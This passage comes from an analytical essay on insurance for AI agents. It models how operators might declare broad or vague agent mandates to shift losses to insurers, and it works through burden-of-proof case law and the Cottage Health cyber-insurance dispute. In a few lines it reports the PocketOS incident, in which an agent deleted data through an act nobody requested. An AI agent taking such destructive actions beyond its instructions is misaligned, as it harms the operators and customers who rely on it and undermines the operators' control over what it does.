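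Holmstrom also found that fully observing care would allow the ideal contract. He showed that even a noisy signal of care can improve a contract if it costs nothing to obtain and adds information about care beyond what the loss provides. In one of his examples, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If the owner can tell which component failed, the contract can treat a failure outside the repairman's control more leniently.

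The cause of an agent's loss can be a useful signal in the same way. If an agent did something its mandate prohibited, its permissions were probably looser than its mandate, a mismatch that a careful operator would have fixed. This is a good economic argument for a scope-based exclusion, which makes the operator pay for the losses that most strongly suggest carelessness. But the signal stops being useful if the operator can rewrite the mandate without changing the agent, as in the $3,000 example.

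### The price of a broader mandate

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Let *p* be the chance of a loss in a given year, *L* the size of the loss, and *q* the share of losses caused by acts outside the mandate. The insurer pays for all other losses in full. The operator's expected yearly cost is then:

expected cost = premium + *p* × *q* × *L*

Broadening the mandate reduces *q*, because more acts now count as authorized, but it may also raise the premium. On average, it pays when:

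*p* × *L* × (*q* narrow − *q* broad) > rise in premium

For the refund agent, suppose *p* is 2 percent and *L* is $1 million, perhaps from thousands of wrong refunds before anyone notices. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. Under the narrow mandate, with its $200 limit, acts outside the mandate cause 30 percent of losses, so the retailer's expected uninsured loss is $6,000 a year. The broad mandate, which allows any refund and any account change, reduces *q* to 5 percent and the expected uninsured loss to $1,000 a year.

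The broader mandate shifts $5,000 a year in expected losses from the retailer to the insurer, raising the insurer's expected payout from $14,000 to $19,000. If the insurer charges a fair premium, equal to its expected payout, the premium also rises by $5,000. The retailer's total expected cost is $20,000 either way, so a risk-neutral retailer gains nothing from the broader mandate. This holds for any numbers, because a fair premium includes every dollar of expected loss that the operator shifts to the insurer.

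Real insurers also have to cover expenses and make a profit. If the insurer adds 25 percent to the fair premium, the broader mandate costs the retailer $6,250 to save $5,000, and a risk-neutral retailer would do better with the narrow one.

A broader mandate can still pay if the insurer undercharges for it. The insurer might not read the mandate, might not understand what it allows, or might want the retailer's business badly enough to ignore it. The retailer keeps the whole $5,000 if the premium stays at $14,000, and $3,000 if the premium rises by $2,000.

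Declaring a broader mandate can also pay if the retailer is risk-averse and would accept a higher average cost to avoid a ruinous year. In his example, Shavell measures a policyholder's satisfaction by the square root of their wealth, so losing a second $100,000 hurts more than losing the first. By the same measure, a retailer worth $1.5 million would pay up to about $1,350 a year beyond the fair $5,000 increase for the broad mandate. A retailer worth $100 million would pay only about $12 extra.

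The smallest businesses often have less to gain from a broader mandate because they cannot pay a large loss anyway. Shavell calls such businesses judgment-proof and points out that insurance is partly wasted on them because it covers losses they would never have paid. If the retailer has only $200,000, the broad mandate saves it at most $1,000 a year of its own money, much less than the $5,000 increase in the premium. Risk aversion therefore pushes companies most strongly toward a broad mandate when they could pay a $1 million loss but would be badly hurt by it.

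### Wider wording and wider permissions

So far the retailer has changed only its written mandate. The agent has the same credentials, and the expected loss is still $20,000 a year. Broadening the mandate only on paper changes who pays for losses but doesn't directly cause more of them.

Real breadth means the agent can actually do more. Suppose the retailer also gives its agent wider credentials, which raise *p* from 2 to 3 percent, and the insurer doesn't notice and still charges $19,000. The expected loss rises by $10,000 a year, to $30,000. The retailer bears 5 percent of the increase, or $500, and the insurer bears the other $9,500. Because of this moral hazard, the retailer will want the wider credentials if they save it more than $500 a year, perhaps a few hours of an engineer's time, even though they add $10,000 to the expected annual loss.

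| Situation | Premium | Expected uninsured loss | Operator's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate, fair premium | $14,000 | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| Broad mandate, fair premium | $19,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Broad mandate, insurer does not charge for it | $14,000 | $1,000 | $15,000 |
| Broad mandate and wider permissions, insurer does not notice the permissions | $19,000 | $1,500 | $20,500 |
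| Broad mandate and wider permissions, fair premium | $28,500 | $1,500 | $30,000 |

In the fourth row, the insurer has read the broad mandate and charged correctly for its wording, but it still loses money because it could not tell from the mandate that the agent had become more dangerous. If the insurer could also see the permissions, it would charge $28,500, and the retailer would pay for the whole increase in risk.

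The model probably understates the problem because it holds *L* constant. Zhu argues that greater autonomy makes claims more frequent and more severe. If the wider credentials also raised *L* to $1.5 million, the expected loss would rise by $25,000 a year, and the retailer would bear $1,250 of that.

A narrow mandate would have discouraged the retailer from loosening the agent's credentials. If the retailer had kept the $200 limit in its mandate but loosened the credentials anyway, most of the extra losses would have come from unauthorized acts. The exclusion would have applied to those losses, and the retailer would have borne most of the $10,000 itself.

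This is why broadening a mandate only on paper isn't harmless. A retailer might do it purely for insurance reasons, with no intention of changing the agent. If an engineer asks a year later for wider credentials to fix an awkward problem, refusing now saves the retailer only $500 a year, so the agent could end up with wider access without anyone having planned it.

A retailer may also have loosened the credentials first and then broadened the mandate to match. That mandate would at least be accurate, and an insurer that read it would have a fair chance of charging the right price. The insurer can't tell from the mandate alone which of these two retailers it is dealing with.

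### Do insurers charge for breadth?

The best evidence that insurers undercharge is the amount of silent coverage, which Trout and colleagues estimate at more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. They add that many insurance portfolio managers don't know their exposure because nobody asks policyholders about it. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some people in the industry call these warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance.

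Even if the 90 percent figure is right, it supports only part of the argument. An operator with silent coverage can give its agent wider permissions partly at the insurer's expense, but it gains nothing by rewriting the mandate, because the policy has no exclusion for acts outside the mandate. Declaring a broader mandate would pay only if the insurer ignored the mandate when setting the premium but relied on it when refusing claims. That seems fairly unlikely to last, because an insurer careful enough to write the exclusion would probably read the mandate before setting the premium.

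Declaring a broader mandate could still pay for a while, because insurers may underprice the added risk. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that critics of the idea that insurers can act as private regulators have found cases of insurers underpricing risk to gain market share. Liability insurance is also hard to price. Parsons argues in *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance* that it involves forms of moral hazard that are generally absent when people insure their own property, and that these add to insurers' uncertainty.

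Several researchers want insurers to charge directly for the breadth of a mandate. Zhu would make an agent's degree of autonomy one of the main factors in the premium. Trout and colleagues recommend basing premiums on the system's specifications and safeguards. These are proposals, so they show what insurers could do, and perhaps also that insurers don't usually do it yet.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) estimates how badly an insurer would misprice agents if it charged one flat price per product. The estimate comes from 25,000 simulated episodes, each combining a customer, a task and a record of the agent's actions. The customers ranged from businesses whose agents could only read data to those whose agents handled financial operations. Under flat pricing, customers with little exposure overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial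 deployments underpaid by as much as $55,000. Pricing based on both the agent's actions and the customer's exposure reduced the average error from $17,700 to $569.

Flat prices plausibly favor operators with powerful agents. The dollar amounts are less trustworthy, because the researchers' own rules set the size of each simulated loss. Closed claim histories for AI agents don't exist yet, so the researchers had little choice, and nobody can check the refund model's values for *p*, *L* and *q* against real claims. The PocketOS deletion shows that agents can cause serious losses through acts nobody asked for, but one incident can't show what share of losses such acts cause.

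*Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a more radical method of charging for breadth. Before an agent takes any action with side effects, such as issuing a refund, a pricing system would charge for it against a reserve of capital that shrinks as the agent uses its authority. Operators would then pay for the breadth their agents actually used, and the wording of the mandate would matter much less.

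Real breadth may be easier to price than most kinds of carelessness. Shavell distinguishes how careful people are from how much of a risky activity they do, and considers the second generally easier for insurers to observe. A car insurer can find out how many miles someone drives more easily than how attentively they drive. The number of systems an agent can change, or the number of refunds it issues, is more like mileage. But to measure either, an insurer would need access to the agent's credentials and records, which a mandate doesn't provide.

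The evidence that operators are risk-averse is also mixed. Trout treats companies as typically risk-neutral, which would remove this reason for broadening a mandate. Large companies could still have a reason to buy insurance if they were risk-neutral. Parra and Winter suggest that companies are often buying an insurer's help with managing risk as well as protection against losses.

Trout and colleagues cite a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, in which over 90 percent of business leaders wanted insurance tailored to generative AI and more than two-thirds were willing to pay at least 10 percent more for it. Some may be averse to risk, and others may want advice or reassurance that their controls are good enough. But the survey doesn't show that they would pay the fair price of a broad mandate, which raises the premium by 36 percent in the refund model.

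### What might hold operators back

An insurer can refuse to cover an agent whose mandate is too broad. Xu and colleagues argue that insurers can learn to price an agent only if it has a defined role with bounded permissions, because an unrestricted agent doesn't build up a record of comparable tasks. A retailer that authorizes its agent to do anything might therefore receive no offers of cover.

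How much the risk of a refusal matters to the retailer depends on how much it values insurance. A risk-neutral retailer paying a fair premium has the same expected cost with or without cover, so a refusal wouldn't matter to it. By the same square-root measure, a 27 percent chance of ending up with no cover would cancel the whole gain that the retailer worth $1.5 million gets from a fairly priced broad mandate.

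CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* makes such refusals sound realistic. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants governments to license independent organizations to verify AI systems so that insurers don't have to guess at the risk. In the meantime, insurers already retreating from AI have little reason to accept a mandate they dislike, though a newer insurer trying to win customers might be less strict.

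Customers could also object to a broad mandate. Shoppers rarely see a retailer's mandate, but a business that hands its data to another company's agent may well ask for written limits. In the refund model, broadening the mandate saves the retailer at most $5,000 a year, so losing even one modest contract could cost it more than it saved. Trout and colleagues describe a growing lack of trust between vendors and the teams that buy from them, which would encourage buyers to ask for limits. That isn't evidence of how often buyers do so, or of whether they check that the limits in the contract match the agent's credentials.

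A deductible does more to encourage care than to discourage broad wording. Suppose the retailer accepts a deductible of $250,000, the same as in Universal American's fraud policy. If wider credentials then raise *p* from 2 to 3 percent, the retailer bears $2,875 of the $10,000 increase in expected loss instead of $500, so it has more reason to refuse the engineer's request. But broadening the mandate still shifts $750,000 of each affected loss to the insurer. Before any change in the premium, that shift is worth $3,750 a year to the retailer, not much less than the $5,000 it is worth without a deductible.

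Large deductibles may also be a poor fit for liability insurance. In *Liability and liability insurance for medical malpractice*, Danzon finds that the best liability policy is unlikely to include an automatic deductible when courts applying a negligence rule make mistakes, information is imperfect and legal defence is expensive. Malpractice is very different from automated refunds, but operators also face courts that may misjudge whether they took enough care.

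Insurers can also raise premiums after a claim. Parra and Winter show that this doesn't make policyholders more careful if their level of care is the only thing the insurer can't see. It helps when policyholders also differ in other ways the insurer can't see, because avoiding an accident now makes a policyholder look like a better risk next year. This may work poorly for AI agents because an operator can replace the underlying model after a bad year and argue, perhaps correctly, that the old claims are weak evidence about the new agent.

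The remaining threat is that the broad mandate could be used as evidence against the operator in a lawsuit. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) explains that American negligence law requires reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injuries, and that users of AI may be liable if they know, or should know, a system's limits and deploy it in an unreasonably dangerous way. A customer's lawyer could cite a mandate for unlimited refunds and account changes as evidence that the retailer was careless from the start.

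A broad mandate might also make it easier to hold the operator liable without proving carelessness. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their employment, and Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend this doctrine to AI agents. A broad mandate would then bring more of the agent's acts within that scope. But courts and regulators already attribute an agent's acts to its owner, according to Li, so a broad mandate may add little liability in practice.

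Insurance also weakens the threat of liability. Suppose the broad wording alone raises the yearly chance of liability from 2 to 2.1 percent. This adds $1,000 to the expected loss, but an insured retailer bears only $50 of it unless the premium rises. The insurer therefore has much more reason than the retailer to worry about how a court will view the mandate.

The retailer would have to take the threat more seriously if it could lose its cover for being careless. Shavell notes that American law may prohibit insurance for punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. He also expects liability policies to exclude some deliberate negligence, such as a considered corporate decision to disobey a safety regulation. Where a policy is unclear, he thinks courts should be more willing to side with the insurer if the policyholder had substantial control over the careless behavior. An operator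 has almost complete control over the wording of its mandate. The retailer could lose the cover it had broadened the mandate to obtain if a court decided that it had deliberately authorized something reckless.

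## When does a vague mandate pay better than a clear one?

An openly broad mandate is costly because the insurer may charge for it or refuse it, and a customer's lawyer may quote it in court. A vague mandate, such as "The agent may take reasonable steps to resolve customer complaints", is harder to object to, and a busy underwriter might not ask what the steps are. But after a loss, the retailer has no clear wording to rely on and may have to pay lawyers to argue that it is covered.

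### A disputed $1 million claim

The figures in this example are illustrative. Over a holiday weekend, the retailer's agent refunds thousands of customers far more than they paid, and the retailer loses $1 million. Its policy pays only for authorized acts, and the insurer denies that the mandate authorized these refunds. Suing the insurer would cost the retailer $150,000, which it would not get back even if it won.

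If the mandate clearly allowed refunds of any amount, the insurer would pay the full $1 million. If the mandate clearly capped refunds at $200, the insurer would pay nothing, and suing would be pointless. Under the vague mandate, the claim's value depends on the retailer's chance of winning:

value of the claim = chance of winning × $1 million − $150,000

| Mandate | Chance of winning | Value of the claim |
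|---|---|---|
| Clearly broad | No dispute | $1,000,000 |
| Vague, with scope in an exclusion | 60% | $450,000 |
| Vague, with scope in the coverage grant | 35% | $200,000 |
| Clearly narrow | None | $0 |

After the loss, the retailer would prefer the broad mandate, but the vague one is much better than the narrow one. Suing is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 15 percent, so even a fairly weak argument has some value.

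The two sides might also settle. If the retailer has a 60 percent chance of winning and the insurer would spend $150,000 on lawyers, the insurer expects a lawsuit to cost it $750,000. The retailer expects to gain $450,000, so both would prefer any settlement between those amounts. A settlement at the midpoint would pay the retailer $600,000. If its chance of winning were 35 percent, the midpoint would be $350,000.

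### Who has to prove what

The two percentages are guesses, but there is a legal reason to expect a difference. Compare these clauses:

- "We will pay for losses caused by acts within the agent's mandate."
- "We will pay for losses that the agent causes. We will not pay for losses caused by acts outside its mandate."

They appear to cover the same losses, but the first is a coverage grant and the second contains an exclusion. In all 50 American states, the policyholder must first show that the policy covers the loss, according to *Burden of Proof in Coverage Litigation* from IRMI, an insurance reference publisher. The insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. If the exclusion has an exception, the policyholder generally has to prove that the exception applies, as the California Supreme Court held in *Aydin Corp. v. First State Ins. Co.* (1998).

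Aydin made electrical transformers in Palo Alto, and toxic chemicals had contaminated the ground beneath its site. Its insurance policy excluded pollution unless the release was "sudden and accidental". The trial court required the insurer to prove that the release was not sudden and accidental, and the insurer failed. The Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that Aydin should have had to prove that the release met that description. Aydin had conceded that any mistake about the burden of proof would have affected the result, so it lost its judgment even though the evidence had not changed.

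The court reasoned that a policyholder usually knows more about its operations than its insurer does, and that putting the burden on the insurer would "reward ignorance". An operator with poor logs raises the same concern. If the retailer's logs don't show what its customers complained about, nobody can tell whether the refunds were reasonable. The missing logs hurt the insurer if scope is in an exclusion, but the retailer if it is in the coverage grant.

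Courts look at what a clause does rather than where it appears in the policy, and they don't always agree. In *Essex Insurance Company v. Michael E. Foley, et al.* (2011), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Alabama considered a liability policy that covered only operations named in the policyholder's paperwork. The policyholder had described its business on the application only as "Marina", and a restaurant worker was injured at the site. The court treated this limit as an exclusion because it narrowed an otherwise broad grant of coverage, so the insurer had the burden of proof.

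In *Snell v. United Specialty* (2024), a federal appeals court, also applying Alabama law, took the opposite view of a similar clause. The policy covered only landscaping, and the court called this a limit on coverage, not an exclusion (quoted in Florida Construction Legal Updates' *Specified or Designated Operations Endorsement*). A New York appellate court reached the same conclusion about a contractor's policy that listed carpentry and wallboard installation but not demolition, according to Bressler's *New York Appellate Court Rules That Classification Limitations in Policy Describe Scope*. If these rulings are a guide, an AI policy that covers only the functions it lists would leave the burden of proof with the operator.

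The burden of proof matters mainly when the facts are in doubt. Judges generally decide what a policy means as a question of law, without asking who has the burden. A gap as wide as 60 to 35 percent is therefore more plausible when the logs are poor than when the parties disagree only about what "reasonable steps" means.

### Whose unclear words count against whom

Under a separate rule, *contra proferentem*, courts read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it. *A Theory of Insurance Policy Interpretation*, a law review article, calls this the first principle of insurance law and notes that the drafter is almost always the insurer. Courts also read exclusions narrowly, as Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* tells companies facing the new AI exclusions. They read coverage grants generously, which the California Supreme Court thought would help policyholders meet their burden.

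But the retailer wrote the mandate, so the rule could work against it. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of American law that courts often consult. *Rules of Policy Interpretation Reflect Lingering Policyholder Bias in the ALI's Restatement* (Foggan and Padgett, 2020) reproduces the institute's rule for liability insurance. Under that rule, courts should interpret an ambiguous term against whichever party supplied it, unless that party can show that a reasonable policyholder would have understood the term differently.

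If the mandate counts as a term of the policy, the retailer starts at a disadvantage because it supplied the term. The exception still lets it argue that no reasonable retailer would read "reasonable steps" as forbidding the refunds. Foggan and Padgett think the exception gives policyholders an unfair advantage. Foggan, who was the insurance industry's liaison to the Institute, objects partly because the Institute's rule departs from what courts do. They argue that many courts would construe a term against a policyholder that supplied it, and wouldn't use *contra proferentem* at all if the two sides had negotiated the policy.

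Negotiation is fairly common in commercial insurance. Law Journal Newsletters' *Returning Contra Proferentem to Its Roots* (2012) points to property policies with custom wording, bought by companies that have full-time risk managers and professional advisers. A large operator that negotiated its AI cover may therefore get little help from contra proferentem, while a small operator that accepted a standard policy has a better chance of benefiting from it.

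Foggan and Padgett also want courts to look for outside evidence of what the parties meant before applying any tiebreaker. If the retailer had told its underwriter by email that a manager approves every refund above $200, the vague mandate would help the retailer very little, because the email would show what both sides had understood.

The retailer's best argument may be that the insurer's own wording is ambiguous. In *Essex*, the clause covered operations "specified in the application" and "described" on the policy's declarations page, which listed boat storage, fuelling and store sales. The insurer argued that an operation had to appear in both places, while the policyholder argued that either was enough. The court found both readings reasonable and adopted the policyholder's. The ambiguity it resolved was in the insurer's word "and", not the policyholder's word "Marina".

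The same tactic might work against an exclusion for acts "outside the agent's mandate". If a mandate neither allows nor forbids an act, it is unclear whether the act is "outside" it, and a court could resolve that doubt in the retailer's favor because the insurer chose the word. If the clause instead excluded every act that the mandate "does not expressly authorize", the retailer would have much less to argue about, and a vague mandate might hurt the retailer as much as a narrow one.

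One-word descriptions have had mixed success. The judge in *Essex* thought that "marina", in its ordinary sense, could include an on-site restaurant, as Malecki reports in *Beware of limiting endorsements in the CGL*. But in a 2008 case described in Rough Notes, an insurance trade magazine, a Pennsylvania federal court found "restaurant" unambiguous. An employee had a car accident while delivering food, and the court held that the word did not include delivery.

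A precise answer on the insurance application can also override a loose description. In *Snell*, somebody was hurt using an in-ground trampoline that the landscaper had installed. The court was willing to assume that "landscaping" was ambiguous and to read it his way. He still lost, because he had answered "No" when the application asked whether he built or installed recreational equipment, and Alabama law treated the application as part of the policy. If the retailer's application asks whether the agent can change customer accounts, a "No" could similarly defeat a claim that "reasonable steps" would otherwise have covered.

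When a policy covers only the operations listed, Malecki, an insurance consultant, advises brokers to list as many as they can or to state them as broadly as possible. He also tells them to make sure the underwriter understands the business, so his advice supports broad descriptions but not vague ones.

### What the insurer has to overlook

The retailer chooses its wording before any loss, so the premium matters too. In the refund model, the retailer has a 0.5 percent chance each year of a $1 million loss that insurance would cover under the broad mandate but not under the narrow one. Suppose that under the vague mandate, every such loss is disputed in court and the retailer has a 60 percent chance of winning.

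An insurer that overlooks the vague wording charges nothing extra, so the retailer gains 0.5 percent of $450,000, or $2,250 a year. If the insurer notices the wording, it adds 0.5 percent of $750,000, or $3,750, to the premium to cover its expected payments and legal costs. The retailer is then $1,500 a year worse off than with the narrow mandate, which equals the two sides' combined expected legal costs. A fairly priced broad mandate would shift the same losses to the insurer without the lawsuit.

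If the insurer also overlooked breadth, the retailer would do even better with a broad mandate, which would gain it the whole $5,000. Vagueness is the better choice only when the insurer charges for breadth or refuses to cover it, but misses vagueness. An underwriter who scans for alarming phrases such as "any amount", or who only checks that a mandate exists, could miss it. An underwriter who asks for a list of the agent's permissions probably wouldn't miss it.

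### Theories of deliberately incomplete contracts

Economists have several explanations for why people deliberately leave gaps in contracts. In *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (1998), Bernheim and Whinston show that when a court cannot verify some aspects of performance, it is often best to leave other aspects unspecified, even if a court could verify them. For example, a buyer and seller might fix the price but not the quantity. The seller then has a reason to provide good quality, because a satisfied buyer will order more.

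By analogy, an insurer that cannot verify how well the retailer supervises its agent might prefer an undefined scope, so that it could treat careful operators generously and careless ones strictly. But the gaps Bernheim and Whinston describe are part of a well-designed contract, and they work because one party can use its discretion to discipline the other. The retailer's vague mandate gives discretion to a court and benefits the retailer at the insurer's expense. Bernheim and Whinston's result therefore gives the retailer no reason to expect that such a mandate would improve the contract overall.

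Spier's *Incomplete Contracts and Signaling* (1992) fits the retailer's position better. She proves that when one party has private information and clauses are costly to draft or enforce, contracts are less complete than they would be if both sides had the same information, and that an omission can signal what kind of party is proposing the contract. The retailer knows more about its agent than the insurer does, and a $150,000 lawsuit is a cost of enforcement. Asking the insurer to list "changes to customer accounts" as a covered function would reveal that the agent makes such changes, and the insurer might then raise the premium, so the retailer has a reason not to ask.

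A vague mandate can also count against the retailer. If operators with dangerous agents tend to write vague mandates, a sensible insurer will learn to treat vagueness as a sign of risk and charge a higher premium. Spier's theory explains why an operator might leave something out, but it doesn't imply that insurers will keep overlooking the omission.

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023) also point out in *More is Less* that private information usually distorts a contract without removing a provision, which is why Spier needs the fixed cost. Their own explanation requires no private information. Each clause gives the parties another point of comparison when they argue about something the contract doesn't cover, so adding one can make renegotiation harder. If a mandate lists refunds and address changes, the parties might argue about whether a password reset is more like one or the other. But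 their model concerns a buyer and seller who both want to reach a new deal, whereas the retailer and its insurer are dividing a loss that has already happened.

*Nitpicky Insurers and the Law of Contracts* (Bourgeon and Picard, 2017) models an insurer that normally pays claims without investigating. If a claim looks suspicious, the insurer can pay for an audit, and it may then reduce the payment if the evidence makes the alleged misconduct more likely than not. It audits only when it expects to save more than the audit costs.

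Bourgeon and Picard prove that, if the circumstances of an accident reveal enough about the policyholder's care and audits are not too expensive, the best insurance law allows some reductions in payouts. The law may still need to limit their size, because careful people sometimes have suspicious-looking accidents. In the published version, *Insurance law and incomplete contracts* (2020), they also identify conditions under which the policyholder should have the burden of proof, provided that insurers face penalties for acting in bad faith.

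The model assumes that investigations are costly and that courts weigh probabilities, and both assumptions fit the refund dispute. But the court in the model judges the policyholder's behavior against a standard the policyholder doesn't write. Such a court would ask whether the retailer had limited the agent's credentials and checked its refunds, and a generous reading of the mandate would help the retailer very little.

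Under the model, a vague mandate may also be more useful for small claims than large ones. An insurer has no reason to spend $5,000 investigating a $3,000 claim, even if it would certainly win. The retailer could therefore collect on many small, doubtful claims without having to defend the mandate's wording, unless the claims fell below its deductible.

### The duty to be clear

British law discourages vague descriptions more than American contract theory might suggest. Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, a business buying insurance must give a "fair presentation of the risk". It must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, in a way that a prudent insurer would find reasonably clear and accessible. According to the government's notes on the Act, the clarity requirement targets "data dumps", and an overly brief or cryptic presentation would not be expected to meet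 it either.

An agent's power to change any customer's account would almost certainly be material. The retailer could not easily excuse its silence by saying that only its engineers knew about the credentials. Under the Act, the retailer is treated as knowing what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know, plus whatever a reasonable search would have revealed. A manager who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids checking also counts as knowing it.

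The retailer may have a loophole, because a business that has not disclosed everything can still satisfy the duty of disclosure if it has told the insurer enough to show a prudent insurer that it should ask more. The retailer could argue that a prudent insurer would have asked which steps "reasonable steps" meant, and that this insurer never did. But the requirement of clarity would still apply, and two words may not be enough to alert anyone to a problem with the agent's credentials. If the insurer did ask, the retailer's answers would become part of the presentation, according to the notes on another section of the *Insurance Act 2015*, and the retailer would have little freedom to be vague.

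The insurer has no remedy unless it shows that, given a fair presentation, it would have refused the contract or offered different terms. This may be difficult for an insurer that never asks anyone what their agents can do. The remedy also depends on whether the retailer's breach was deliberate or reckless. The insurer has to prove that it was, and an internal message proposing to keep the mandate vague "for insurance purposes" would help.

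In the United States, an insurer that wants to rescind a policy usually has to identify a material misstatement. "The agent takes reasonable steps" is much harder to prove false than "The agent cannot change customer accounts", so a vague mandate may be safer in this respect than a narrow one that the agent's credentials contradict. An incomplete description still carries some risk. IRMI's *The ISO Classification System and the CGL Policy* warns that an operation missing from a liability policy may be evidence that the policyholder failed to disclose it, and may lead the insurer to seek rescission.

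### Delay and certainty

Disputes are also slow. The accident in *Essex* happened in May 2009, and the ruling came in May 2011. Even then, the court considered only whether the insurer had to defend the marina company against the injured man's lawsuit, and left open whether the insurer would have to pay any damages.

A two-year wait would reduce the value of the retailer's disputed claim from $450,000 to about $364,000. This assumes an interest rate of 8 percent, legal costs due at the start, and no interest added to the award by the court. The retailer would also have to manage without the $1 million in the meantime.

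The uncertainty also lowers the claim's value to the retailer. By the earlier square-root measure of satisfaction, a retailer worth $1.5 million before the loss would value a 60 percent chance of winning at about $372,000 rather than $450,000, even without any delay. At a 35 percent chance, the value falls from $200,000 to about $126,000. This makes a broad mandate at a fair price look better than a vague one, though it doesn't make the narrow mandate more attractive once the loss has happened.

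The wait is easier to bear under a liability policy that includes a duty to defend. In *Essex*, the insurer was paying for the marina company's defence while trying to establish that it didn't have to. Under Alabama law, an insurer can refuse to defend only if neither the lawsuit's allegations nor the evidence shows a covered accident. If customers sued the retailer over something its agent had done, a vague mandate might therefore be enough to make the insurer pay the retailer's lawyers, even if it eventually proved that it didn't have to cover the damages. The retailer would get no such help with the refund loss, because that is its own money.

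Lawyers who act for policyholders generally recommend clarity. Jones Day, for example, advises companies to negotiate clear definitions of terms such as "AI" and "use" before renewing a policy. That advice concerns the insurer's wording, so a company could follow it and still keep its own mandate vague. But it would be odd to pay lawyers to make the policy clear and then take the risk of a vague mandate.

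### Vagueness without a motive

Many mandates are probably vague for reasons unrelated to insurance. The retailer cannot list every complaint a customer might make, or every sensible response. Bourgeon and Picard observe that insurance contracts rely on broad standards such as "reasonable care" and "good faith" for the same reason, since the circumstances of losses are too varied for a policy to list them all.

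Insurers accept loose limits on human authority too. An opinion published by the Illinois Courts quotes a liability policy that insures employees, "but only for acts within the scope of their employment" or while they perform duties related to the business. The parallel with AI agents is inexact because that clause determines whether the employee is insured, and the employer has its own cover. Courts also have much more experience deciding what falls within a person's job than deciding which refunds are a reasonable step for software to take.

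A precise rule can fail to cover the case that matters most. The PocketOS agent's rule about git commands was clear, but it arguably did not cover the deletion. A looser rule against "any destructive action without approval" would have covered it, though it would have left some room for argument about what counts as destructive.

An underwriter therefore can't infer a motive from vague wording alone. The agent's credentials are better evidence. If they cap refunds at $200 and block account changes, "reasonable steps" may just be a practical description of the remaining work. The vagueness looks much more suspicious if the credentials allow unlimited refunds and the retailer left this out of its application.

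## What happened when cyber insurers tied payment to declared security practices?

Cyber insurers faced a similar problem years before anyone insured AI agents. They couldn't easily see inside customers' networks, so they asked customers to describe their own security, and some insurers later used those descriptions to refuse claims. The descriptions were roughly equivalent to mandates under a scope-based rule, because customers supplied them and insurers held customers to them.

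### Cottage Health's self-assessment

In the autumn of 2013, anyone on the internet could read the medical records of about 32,500 patients of Cottage Health, which runs hospitals around Santa Barbara, California. Its insurer, Columbia Casualty, traced the breach to a server setting that allowed anonymous file access, which made the records available through Google. Cottage's cyber policy began on October 1, about a week before the exposure. It covered privacy claims up to $10 million, with a $100,000 deductible.

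Patients sued, and the case settled for $4.125 million. Columbia Casualty paid that sum and more than $1 million in legal defence and breach response costs, but reserved the right to ask for the money back. It asked for repayment in its *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016), which relied on a "Risk Control Self Assessment" that Cottage had filled in when it applied for the policy.

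| Cottage answered "Yes" to | Columbia alleged |
|---|---|
| Checking for security patches every week and installing them within 30 days | Some software was so old that nobody issued patches for it any more |
| Replacing factory default settings | Default settings had allowed anonymous access since the server's operating system first went in |
| Reassessing security threats at least once a year | Cottage did no regular risk assessments and reviewed its security policies every three years |
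| Having a way to detect unauthorized access | Cottage had no vulnerability scanner |
| Requiring vendors to have enough money or insurance to pay for a breach | The vendor involved in this breach had neither |

Cottage could have contested some of this. A vulnerability scanner looks for weaknesses an attacker might use, so a hospital without one may still notice an intruder. Other questions contained words such as "qualified" and "securely", whose meaning is open to dispute.

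The policy gave Columbia several grounds for refusing to pay if an answer in the application was wrong. It excluded losses arising from any "failure of an Insured to continuously implement the procedures and risk controls" in the application. It also made maintaining those controls a condition of cover, and it became void if the application contained a material misstatement.

Columbia could invoke the exclusion without showing that Cottage's security was reckless. Insurance Thought Leadership's *The Devil Is in the Details of Cyber* notes that the insurer alleged no willful or reckless conduct, although the 2016 complaint accused Cottage of misstating its controls either negligently or with intent to deceive. People buy liability insurance in large part to cover ordinary carelessness, so an exclusion this wide took back a good part of the cover Columbia had sold.

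Each "Yes" gave Cottage another way to lose its cover. A customer that had read the exclusion closely would have wanted to promise as little as possible. A limit in an agent mandate has the same drawback. When the retailer writes "up to $200", it lets the agent spend that much and also promises that the agent won't spend more. The retailer can avoid breaking that promise by leaving the limit out.

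One of the exclusion's exceptions worked in the opposite direction from a scope-based rule. Cottage kept its cover if a person insured under the policy had deliberately bypassed a control without Cottage's authorization. Columbia replied that the controls had never existed, so nobody had bypassed them. A retailer whose policy had this wording would want to show that its agent had bypassed a real control without permission, so it would have no reason to broaden the agent's mandate. But a court would first have to decide whether software can be an "Insured Person", which seems doubtful.

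No federal court had ruled on the exclusion nearly four years after the breach. Columbia first sued in May 2015, and the court dismissed the case that July because the policy required the two sides to try mediation or arbitration first. The ruling did not address the exclusion (Business Insurance, 2015). Mediation failed, and Columbia sued again in May 2016, this time also seeking rescission. The court then paused the second suit in favor of a parallel state case (Sistrunk, 2017, *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told*). Columbia was still appealing the pause in September 2017 (Mealey's, 2017).

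California's attorney general had more success. In November 2017 Cottage agreed to pay the state $2 million to settle allegations that it had left software unpatched and used default or weak passwords, according to the Santa Barbara Independent. The settlement didn't establish that the allegations were true, but they closely match Columbia's account of the hospitals' security. The state also alleged that Cottage had exposed another 4,500 patients' records in 2015, the year of Columbia's first lawsuit. The risk of losing $5 million in cover may have made Cottage more careful, but not in time to prevent the 2015 exposure.

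### One signature at International Control Services

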